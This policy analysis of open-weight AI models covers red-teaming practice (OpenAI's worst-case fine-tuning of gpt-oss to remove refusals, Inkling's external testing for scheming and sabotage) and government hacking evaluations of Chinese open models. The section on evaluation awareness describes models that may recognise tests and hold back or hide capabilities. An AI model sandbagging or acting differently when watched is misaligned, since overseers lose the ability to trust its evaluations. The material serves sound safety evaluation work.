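The most distinctive argument for an exemption is that open models already get more scrutiny than any commissioned audit could provide. Brookings contrasts them with closed models, whose inner workings only company employees can examine. The letter's signatories point to open-source software, which they believe has shown that public code can be more secure than secret code.

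Published weights allow checks that a paid service does not. Outsiders can run as many tests as they can afford, without the developer watching or blocking them. They can repeat a test a year later on the same model. They can record the numbers passing through the network while it answers a question, or retrain it to see how it would answer if it did not refuse. Casper and co-authors credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

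A simple formula shows what the argument needs. If n people examine a model independently, and each has a probability p of finding a particular flaw, then:

chance that someone finds it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The case for openness is strongest when many outsiders test a model independently. If five commissioned auditors each have a 20% chance of finding a flaw, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will find it. With 200 outsiders who each have only a 2% chance, that figure rises to 98%. With only 20 such outsiders, it is 33%, and it is lower still if they all run the same public tests, because they then tend to miss the same flaws.

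How many people actually examine an open model matters more than how many could. Casper and co-authors put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million a month, but most people download a model to use it. Examining a large model is also expensive. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* puts K3's files at about 1.56 terabytes, roughly a hundred times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes, so an examiner has to rent or own powerful hardware before starting. The comparison with software is also imperfect, because a programmer can find a fault by reading code, but nobody can find one by reading a list of a trillion numbers.

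Outside researchers also have no duty to examine a model. They choose models that interest them and stop when the grant ends, so a derivative with a few thousand users may go unexamined. A commissioned auditor has to finish the job and report the result. Outside researchers also cannot start work until the model is released.

Some information stays hidden however many people examine a model's weights. Outsiders might discover in July that Alder's model helps beginners to attack water pumps. They could not learn from the weights whether Alder's red team had reported this in April, what Alder did about it, or who decided to publish anyway. Developers usually keep their training data and internal test results private too. Casper, Rishi Bommasani (one of the originators of the marginal-risk framework) and their co-authors complain that the documents accompanying a release often omit even how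 much hazardous data the developer filtered out. They conclude that a science of managing these risks needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

Open weights let outsiders do part of an auditor's work. These outsiders can find out how a model behaves, sometimes better than a short commissioned test would, but they cannot check most of what the developer claims to have done.

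### Paying developers to be open and safe

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would offer developers something in return for safer open models. The first concerns antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. Leading American labs want Congress to protect them from liability when they work together against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to stop the law from deterring legitimate cooperation of this kind. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request a ruse.

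In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute on 23 October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose a safe harbor, a legal shield for companies that meet stated conditions. To qualify, a lab would have to commit to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, and each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The schedule matters because American labs now release open models as one-off events, so businesses that want to build on open models cannot plan around them and often choose Chinese ones.

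This proposal comes from people who want more open models, but it puts an outside check before release. The check is voluntary only in that a lab can decline the shield. A lab that earns its money from closed models might also be content to see its open version fail, because it could then keep the weights private. The proposal's effects would depend largely on who chose the evaluator and what obligations the lab had after a failure.

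Hedlin wants the government to make safer open models a national priority. He accepts that open models will probably need their own safety rules, but thinks leaving the market to China would result in more dangerous models worldwide. The United States has the researchers and, by one estimate, three-quarters of the world's computing capacity, so he believes it is best placed to develop safeguards that users cannot easily remove. He also expects talks with China to go better if both countries publish frontier open models, because an American proposal to restrict them would otherwise look like an attempt to hold back a rival.

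Hedlin's main proposal is an advance market commitment. The government would publish criteria for performance and safety, promise tens of billions of dollars, and pay only developers whose models meet the criteria. Federal agencies would prefer secure American open models when they need to adapt a model or run it themselves. He also suggests that closed labs sell American developers of open models the right to train on the closed models' answers.

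The payment would give developers a reason to submit to a safety test without compelling them, though a developer that didn't need the money could ignore it. The bigger problem is that a government could promise billions for a safety property that nobody yet knows how to build reliably. Casper and co-authors expect even the best defences only to make a model's safeguards harder to remove. Removing hazardous biology from training data has worked well in some experiments, but one attempt with gpt-oss proved ineffective.

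### Who gains

Most of the letter's prominent signatories would profit from what they ask for. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run downloaded models. Meta and Mistral publish weights, and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz fund startups that cannot afford the best closed services. Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks AI can sell access to models that other companies paid to train. Two days before the letter, nearly 200 startups wrote to President Trump, saying that a ban on Chinese open models would raise their costs.

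Companies that sell closed models would gain from stricter treatment of open ones, which compete with them on price. David Sacks, who had helped keep the June order voluntary, warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape safety rules to keep rivals out. Anthropic has the clearest interest. It has published no open weights, and the White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3, though a Moonshot executive had already denied distillation. Amodei denies that he aims to protect the business, and the testing he proposes would also cover Anthropic's models. But a company that already tests heavily would find such a rule easier to meet than a newcomer would.

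OpenAI has interests on both sides because it sells closed models and also publishes gpt-oss, which is open-weight. On 22 July Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. OpenAI signed the industry letter within the week.

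## What outside experts can learn by red-teaming an open model

Supporters and opponents of compulsory review mostly agree that outsiders should test capable open models. But red-teaming answers some questions much better than others, and it is weakest on the one people most want answered, whether a release is safe. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, and Thinking Machines' Inkling, released in July 2026, show how red-teaming works in practice.

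### From a list of harms to a release decision

Alder, the hypothetical company with the pump-controller problem, must first choose which harms to test for, because no team can test for everything. In 2025 OpenAI tracked three kinds of dangerous ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI research that could speed up AI development itself. It ran worst-case tests on gpt-oss only for weapons and hacking, because it judged that a little extra training would not bring the model's AI research ability up to the danger level. Some harms are easy to leave off such a list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that attackers may be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which a red team would miss if it tested only what the open model itself will do.

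Alder then has to find testers. For biology, it needs people with hands-on laboratory experience, because much of what beginners lack is practical knowledge that rarely gets written down. When OpenAI needed a human baseline for one of its biology tests, it used 19 scientists who all had doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Alder also needs to vet the testers, since they will handle an unreleased model, sometimes without its safeguards.

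OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three roles for outside testers: independent evaluations, in which they apply their own methods; methodology reviews, in which they critique the company's methods; and sessions in which specialists try realistic tasks with the model. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biologists wrote their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help a motivated novice carry them out.

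How much testers can learn depends on their access. Through a chat window, they see only the model's answers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says such testing is useful for open models but cannot reveal the risks from modifying them. Testers with deeper access might get a version that doesn't refuse requests, the model's written reasoning, or the weights.

Alder's red team has three weeks and starts by testing the model as released, because most users will never change it. The testers make harmful requests, some open and some disguised, hold long conversations, and give the model tools to see what it does with them. They also make harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a model that refuses those frustrates honest users.

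Worst-case testing comes next. Alder's engineers prepare a copy that no longer refuses, keep it on a secure machine, and let the testers repeat the dangerous tasks. The engineers may also train this copy further in the dangerous subject, as a capable attacker might. The testers then give the same tasks to the best open models already available, so Alder can judge how much its own model would add.

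The red team writes up its findings, and the public usually sees a summary in the model card, the document that accompanies a release. These summaries can leave out a lot. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several of the more detailed reports with STREAM, a checklist of 23 things a report should say about a chemical or biological test. At least one report met 16 of these in full or in part, but the description of any single test generally met far fewer, so a reader may see a model's score without enough information to interpret it.

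Alder's managers then decide whether to publish. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the worst-case tests of gpt-oss. Outside experts advised on the tests, but OpenAI did not ask them to approve the release.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

If the testers get Alder's model to plan a working attack on a pump controller, they have shown that it can. If they try for three weeks and fail, they have shown only that their own methods did not work:

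best result the testers got ≤ best result anyone could get

A red team's result is a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI gave this warning about its own hacking tests of gpt-oss, adding that better tools or better ways of drawing out the model's abilities could substantially raise the scores.

Refusals are the most obvious reason for the gap. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI gave gpt-oss long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released version scored about zero because it refused to answer. A copy trained not to refuse, and to do better at biology, beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%. Testers who saw only the released version could have reported that the model knew nothing useful.

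Testers can also miss a capability by chance. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in 100 attempts on average. A tester who tries 50 times has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries 500 times has a more than 99% chance of at least one. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of a set of professional-level hacking problems. They thought a well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws could make this many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden in a live network probably could not.

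Worst-case testing narrows the gap because it removes the model's refusals and gives it training and tools that an attacker might give it. Tse and colleagues describe simulated tampering as a way to get a tighter upper bound. The result is an upper bound only for attackers with less skill, data and computing power than the testers. For better-equipped attackers, it is still a lower bound, though a higher and more useful one.

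The estimate also becomes outdated, because in two years an attacker will be able to run the same weights inside better software, with tools that did not exist when the red team tested them.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imitated an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialised data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They trained copies of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. They used OpenAI's best internal training methods, so few real attackers would have done better at the time.

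They compared these copies with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged that model to be below "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The biology copy was generally the strongest of the open models but weaker than o3. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and trailed on the other tests. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four tests of its own, on which the copy did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than R1-0528 with web access. Neither the copy nor o3 matched the experts at finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure.

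Extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and no model broke into any of five simulated networks unaided. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. None of the several other methods they tried raised the scores by more than four percentage points.

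Different methods all stalled at about the same level, which is decent evidence that the team was near the limit of what anyone could get from gpt-oss in 2025. It isn't conclusive, because the methods shared some weaknesses. The training data was fairly small and contained no real examples of previously unknown software flaws, and the software around the model was simple.

The comparison with other open models probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added. The team gave special training only to its own model, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with the others.

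Worst-case testing can also show that a safeguard doesn't work. OpenAI had cut some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data by about half. To see whether this had helped, OpenAI compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had no such cut. With refusals removed from both, the two models performed about equally well in biology, which suggests the cut gave little protection.

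Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities available in open models but would not significantly advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

### What the reviewers changed, and what they couldn't

OpenAI asked METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models), SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the study before release. They received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had one hour to question the researchers. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. As a result, it trained the model on more laboratory procedures with errors in them, added a test built from procedures not available online, and replaced an outdated virology test.

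OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations:

- Let the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best. OpenAI had done this for part of the study and expected little gain from doing it everywhere.
- Drop ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, from the definition of dangerous capability, because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same information.
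- Estimate how far an open model could fill the gaps when a closed one refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions anyway, since most were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so the estimate would say little about real attacks.

METR (2025) pointed out that o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, with ProtocolQA the exception. OpenAI's judgement that both o3 and gpt-oss were below the danger level therefore seems to have relied heavily on that one test. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for the danger level and a justification for including ProtocolQA. OpenAI explained what the test added and said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", but it did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them.

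Outsiders could check how OpenAI had measured gpt-oss, but not what score would have stopped the release. METR considered its urgent recommendation on this issue only partly addressed and its other five urgent recommendations implemented.

METR's suggestions had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days, using data OpenAI could obtain. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven suggestions for drawing out the model's abilities but only two of its six for extra tests. OpenAI did not ask METR for a general assessment of the model or an opinion on whether to publish the weights.

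OpenAI later explained that it had asked for a review of its methods because few organisations outside the major labs can run worst-case training on this scale. That is a fair reason not to ask reviewers to repeat the training, but it doesn't justify denying them access to the modified model, which SecureBio did test, both by hand and with automated tests.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling, its first open-weight model, on 15 July 2026. It published the weights of the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, noted that the company had held these back until it finished testing. The four outside organisations with early access each had their own area:

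| Organisation | Area | What the testers looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse | Breaches of the company's written rules for the model's behaviour |
| Handshake AI | Vulnerable users | Harmful responses about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Weapons and hacking | Dangerous abilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, and in cybersecurity |
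| Apollo Research | Loss of control | Scheming, sabotage, and signs that the model can tell when it is under test |

This testing covered more areas than the outside review of gpt-oss, which dealt with biology and hacking. Handshake AI's area is a useful addition because a distressed user can be harmed without an attacker or modified weights. Some outside testers held long, open-ended conversations with the model to find problems that a single question would not reveal.

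The company also ran its own tests of what the model knew about dangerous subjects, whether it could use that knowledge, how it responded to requests for harmful content, and how it behaved when it had tools. Another set of tests paired harmful requests with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the model, as released, scored 78.0% on adversarial requests in FORTRESS, a public safety test. Five other open models scored between 36.0% and 77.6%, while Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0%. But Fable scored only 55.1% on the harmless requests, compared with Inkling's 95.9%. Inkling still sometimes complied with harmful requests phrased indirectly or as role play. The company called this typical of open models and advised anyone building on Inkling to add filters. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small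 Model Card* (2026) reports the same weakness in the smaller model, which scored 71.6% on the adversarial requests.

Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. In the worst-case tests, these versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and performed about as well as existing open models.

According to Thinking Machines, the outside testers also found no abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what people can already do with open models. In tests of safeguards, they did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. The company reached the same conclusion and published both models.

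Thinking Machines' worst-case study seems to have been less demanding than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training its models to stop refusing, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to get better at biology and hacking. We can therefore learn a good deal from the Inkling result about attackers who only remove the refusals, but less about those who also have specialised data and a lot of computing power.

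The public also has less information about Inkling's testing than about OpenAI's review. OpenAI listed the reviewers' recommendations and its replies, and METR published its own account. Thinking Machines summarized the findings of Inkling's four testers in a few sentences, so a reader can't tell how long each team had, what it tried, or whether any of them disagreed with the conclusion. Willison found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs.

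### "No worse than existing models"

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on a comparison with open models that people could already download. A weakness of this marginal-risk test is that the standard moves, because each model that passes joins the group that developers compare the next one with.

The standard for comparison changed during the gpt-oss study. OpenAI began by comparing its model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which came out while the work was under way. The new models were about as good at biology as the specially trained copy of gpt-oss, which supported the conclusion that releasing gpt-oss would not advance the state of the art. A few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like a modest step forward.

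The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A developer who promises that its model will be no more dangerous than existing open models is therefore accepting roughly the level of danger that the leading closed models posed four months earlier, and that level keeps rising.

Imprecise tests make it harder to detect a gradual rise in danger from one model to the next. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error several points wide, so a developer could honestly call a model comparable to its predecessors even if it is three points more dangerous.

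Dangerous abilities can also become available on less hardware, even when the abilities themselves don't increase. Inkling-Small scores 40 on a general capability index, against 41 for Inkling, with less than a third of the parameters. Its compressed version runs on one high-end Nvidia chip, while Inkling's needs at least four. Comparing only the scores would miss this difference.

Both companies saw the problem. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that small increases don't add up to a dangerous level unnoticed. OpenAI had an absolute limit but did not publish it. Thinking Machines called a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. It plans to publish more detailed conditions for halting a release. Until it does,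 its conclusion about Inkling is mainly relative. That was probably good enough for a model well behind the frontier, but it would be a poor basis for releasing a leading one.

### How many developers do this

Few developers come close to either example. When Casper and co-authors reviewed the field, they knew of only one frontier open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported training it for misuse before release to see what would happen. Inkling's developer has since reported doing the same.

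In the broadest count so far, which RAND published in May 2026, Paskov and colleagues found that only one of 37 model families met all four proposed standards. They start from the premise that most existing tests were designed for closed models and overlook risks specific to open ones.

A count of families doesn't show how many were capable enough to need the strictest tests, and some developers may test more than they report. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that developers already do this work voluntarily. It also means that the "existing open models" used for comparison were often released without anyone measuring their own worst case.

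Outside experts still have no standard procedure for red-teaming open models. Casper and co-authors point out that most research on tampering simulates only further training, though models can be modified in other ways, and that safeguards that survive one kind of tampering can fail against another. They worry that without common tests, evaluators will miss dangerous abilities and developers will be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well on whichever test they choose.

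### Few experts and little time

Three reviewers advised on gpt-oss, and four organisations tested Inkling. Few people understand both biological weapons and language models, and developers compete for their time.

A common argument for publishing a model's weights is that it lets many more people test the model. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, partly supports this. It found that, among the studies it examined, most of those that retrained a model or looked inside it needed the weights. But work done after publication comes too late to influence the release, unless the developer widens access in stages.

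Developers could also give testers more time and better access before release. OpenAI worked on a near-final version of gpt-oss and had already tried its method on o4-mini, so a red team could do much of its preparation before the model is finished. A lack of computing power is also less of an obstacle than OpenAI's explanation suggests. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, lets customers train a model while the weights stay on the company's machines. Outside experts could use a similar service to build their own worst-case versions of a model, but the developer would have to exempt them from its usual rules against misuse and monitor them closely.

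### Confidentiality

OpenAI's outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The company says this protects confidential information and ensures accuracy. For gpt-oss, METR reported that the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a passage comparing the published paper with an earlier draft. The passage concerned METR's request for clear danger thresholds, the point on which METR was least satisfied.

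Outsiders can repeat the tests on an open model after its release, so a developer who misreports a dangerous ability risks exposure, but what the red team said in private stays hidden.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better than usual or hide what it can do. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked for signs of this ability in 15 open models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers recorded the numbers computed inside each model as it read text from tests and from ordinary use, then checked how well a simple statistical tool could tell the two apart using those numbers. The tool generally did better on larger models.

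This shows that larger models carry more information about whether they are in a test, but not that they act on it. The researchers left the Qwen models out of their main analysis because these behaved anomalously and did not follow the trend, so the pattern is less universal than the title suggests. The largest model they tested had less than a tenth of Inkling's 975 billion parameters.

Testers of open models are better placed here than most, because they can use the same technique during a test to look for signs that the model recognizes it is being tested. Earlier research cited in the paper found that changing a model's internal state can strengthen or suppress this awareness. Testers of closed models depend on what the developer will show them. OpenAI, for example, let some of its outside testers read its models' written reasoning, partly to catch deliberate underperformance. Worst-case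 training probably helps too, because it pushes the model to do its best at the tasks on which it might hold back. None of these methods can guarantee that a model has shown everything it can do.

### Uses and versions nobody tested

A red team can test only for problems that someone has thought of. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and co-authors contrast this with gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not roll back in this way.

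A more recent example is GLM-5.3, a Z.AI model that vetted security partners examined before its weights became public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that the model turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. A red team could have known in advance that GLM-5.3 was good at finding and exploiting flaws. It would have had a much harder time foreseeing every routine practice that this ability would make dangerous, such as publishing a fix before delivering it to users.

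Red teams do best to test for general abilities as well as particular crimes. If a red team reports that a model can write working exploits from a description of a flaw, browser makers can act on that finding even if nobody on the team thought of Firefox. Defenders then have to work out the consequences themselves, preferably before the model is released.

Derivatives are harder to deal with. Worst-case testing covers many of them in advance, because a version that only lacks refusals should be no more capable than the copy the red team tested. But OpenAI's study covered only attackers within its assumed budget and skills. METR noted that its brief excluded the case of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the result for others to build on. Such a company might have better biological data than OpenAI had.

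Testing derivatives as they appear would be difficult because there are thousands of them, and each worst-case test involves training the model as well as asking it questions. Casper and co-authors list testing on this scale among the field's unsolved problems. For now, a platform like Hugging Face would have to choose which derivatives to examine more closely, perhaps based on download counts or what their makers say they trained them to do.

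## What government tests of open models have found

A developer chooses its own red team and decides how much of the findings to publish, but a government can test a model without the developer's permission once the weights are public. American and British officials have tested several of the strongest Chinese open models this way, mostly to measure how good they are at hacking and how far they trail closed models.

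### The testing bodies

UK AISI has tracked the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. Its American counterpart is part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's current page for it is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which matches the wording of an executive order by President Trump that renames AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA rushing to obey the same order. The evaluations discussed here were published under the name CAISI.

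The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests for dangers such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors in adversaries' models, assesses international competition, and works to ensure American dominance of international standards. Its listed tasks do not include approving or blocking releases.

### Four to seven months behind on hacking

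UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two Chinese open models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. The lag between closed and open models is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can download similar abilities without safeguards.

The institute first gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen need a technical background but little security experience, 25 correspond to one to three years in the field, 19 to three to ten years, and 8 to more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

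GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, both overall and at each of the four difficulty levels. The hardest level had only eight tasks, so each was worth 12.5 percentage points. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The institute based its range of four to seven months on this result and the one on the short tasks.

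V4-Pro doesn't fit that range very well. On the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the best closed models on long attacks. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model may stall due to poor planning as well as a lack of hacking skill.

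Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months in the institute's internal tests. The gap seems to have narrowed, but the newer figure is based on two models.

At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt on the network that used the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.

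### Kimi K3, four days before its weights were due

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested the model together and published preliminary results on 23 July. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to some of their usual tests.

One of these was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task concerns a real flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code, which lets an attacker take over the target.

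K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 earned partial credit for the earlier stages of tasks but did not run its own code on any of the 41. The most capable models ran their own code on 20 tasks on average.

On The Last Ones, a simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine must have reached only about step 15 on average. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. The simulation has no human defenders and does not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

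K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

### What one success in ten can tell us

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate. The usual 95% confidence interval for one success in ten runs from 0.3% to 45%. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of completing at least one of ten runs, while a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten. K3's single success therefore does not show that it finishes such attacks more often than an open model that never finished one.

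The comparison with the best closed model is more reliable. That model completed seven runs in ten. If the two models were equally good, a split as uneven as seven to one would occur only about 2% of the time.

Nor does none in 41 mean never. Suppose K3 had a 7% chance of full success on each ExploitBench task. It would still fail all 41 about one time in 20:

0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05

The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 similar flaws would expect seven working exploits. The calculation assumes the tasks are equally hard, which they aren't. The result also may not apply to other software, since all 41 flaws are in one program. Despite these limitations, K3 was clearly well behind models that succeeded on 20.

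### CAISI's scoring scale

A model may do well in mathematics and badly at hacking, and benchmarks differ in difficulty, so CAISI combines the results with a method from school examinations called item response theory. The method gives each model one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty, choosing the numbers that best fit the record of successes and failures. They are related as follows:

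odds of success = 10^((model's score − task's difficulty) ÷ 400)

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When a model's score equals a task's difficulty, the odds are 1, so the model succeeds half the time. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

A difference of 200 points multiplies the odds of success by the square root of ten, about 3.2. If the weaker model completes a task 25% of the time, its odds are 25 to 75, or 0.33. The stronger model's odds are 0.33 × 3.2, or about 1.05, which is a success rate of 51%.

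In spring 2026, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and Claude Opus 4.6 999. A gap of about 200 points usually makes less difference to a benchmark's average than to tasks of medium difficulty, because the benchmark also includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that neither can. On CAISI's set of hacking puzzles, for instance, V4 scored 32% and Opus 46%.

A single number also hides a model's particular strengths. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, although the formula implies that the model with the higher score, here Opus 4.6, is more likely to succeed at every task.

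### The eight-month figure

In May 2026 CAISI announced that DeepSeek V4 trailed the American frontier by about eight months. V4 was level with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in DeepSeek's own results, and both of those models were about two months old at the time. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference. CAISI used nine, and two of them were not public:

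| Benchmark | Subject | Public | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Yes | 32% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench | Software | No | 44% | 60% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | No | 46% | 63% |
| Three benchmarks, averaged | Mathematics | Yes | 96% | 94% |

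The two models score close to each other on most of the public benchmarks, but V4 falls clearly behind on the two private ones and on hacking. CAISI weights the five subjects equally, so the private benchmarks, which outsiders can't repeat, account for roughly 30% of V4's overall score. Another 20% depends on the hacking result, which CAISI estimated from a subset of the puzzles.

Private tests are still useful because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without improving its ability. The mathematics benchmarks have also become too easy to separate strong models. CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which rules out picking the ones that made V4 look worst. DeepSeek chose which results to include in its own report. CAISI's figure is probably the better guide to how V4 handles unfamiliar work, but it would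 be more convincing if another body had run PortBench.

The choice of comparison models matters even more for cost. CAISI excluded American models that performed much worse than V4 or charged much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was between 53% cheaper and 41% more expensive than that model, depending on the benchmark. UK AISI compared V4 with Opus 4.5, a model of similar hacking ability, and found that V4 cost $0.28 per solved task and Opus $12.50. Both comparisons are legitimate. CAISI's suits a business looking for the cheapest adequate model, but it doesn't show how much cheaper V4 is than the larger American models.

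CAISI also serves a government that wants American models to win. A presentation by NIST (2026) lists tracking competition with China and supporting the adoption of American AI abroad among the centre's focus areas. These aims show in what CAISI chooses to measure. Its late 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking reported, alongside scores for hacking, how few people had downloaded the model and how often it repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points (about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English).

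There is less sign that national interest distorts the scores themselves. CAISI has published results favorable to Chinese developers, including V4's price advantage over GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI and its British counterpart also both found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. The two bodies work together, so their findings are not fully independent, but they used different tasks.

### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

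CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed public report on a single open model. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on machines it rented, and reproduced two of the developer's scores to check its set-up. It judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Some of this apparently quick improvement on the eight months CAISI had reported for V4 may come from the change of tests. The GLM-5.2 evaluation had no benchmark for abstract reasoning, in which V4 had done badly.

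Small differences in set-up can also change a score. GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10% worse in mathematics without a prompt that Z.AI had supplied. It scored 21.4% (±0.9 points) on ExploitBench in this report, but 24% in the joint assessment of K3 two weeks later. Neither document explains the difference, which is about a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

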